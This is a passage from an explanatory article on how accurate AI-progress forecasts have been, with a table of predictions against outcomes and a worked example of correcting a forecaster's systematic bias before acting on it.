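| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
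| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | Not yet | Not yet |

A forecast with a consistent error can still be useful if the buyer knows how to correct it. Suppose a forecaster gives the charitable funder a 30% chance of short timelines half the time and a 10% chance the other half, but the true chances are 60% and 20%. If the funder takes these numbers literally, it always builds capacity, because both are below its threshold of 50%, so the forecasts are worth nothing. A funder that knows to double them spends now when the forecast is 30%, which makes the same forecasts worth 0.8 points on average. Checking old forecasts against results can therefore add value without commissioning new ones.

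The correction can become a mistake if the forecaster improves. If events forecast at 30% now happen 30% of the time, a funder that still doubles the forecast will spend now and lose 3.2 points. Todd says he had corrected two causes of his low forecasts by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. A correction also may not apply to other subjects. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment, so making all their predictions more dramatic would have made some accurate ones worse.

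Asking more people does not remove an error that they share, as the survey of AI researchers shows. Consulting people who tend to err in the opposite direction may help more. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than most forecasters did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised that estimate to 75%. Todd says that developments company leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

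Results on recent AI capabilities mostly fell between the forecasts of the cautious majority and the boldest forecasters. That may not hold for AGI, where neither group has a track record.
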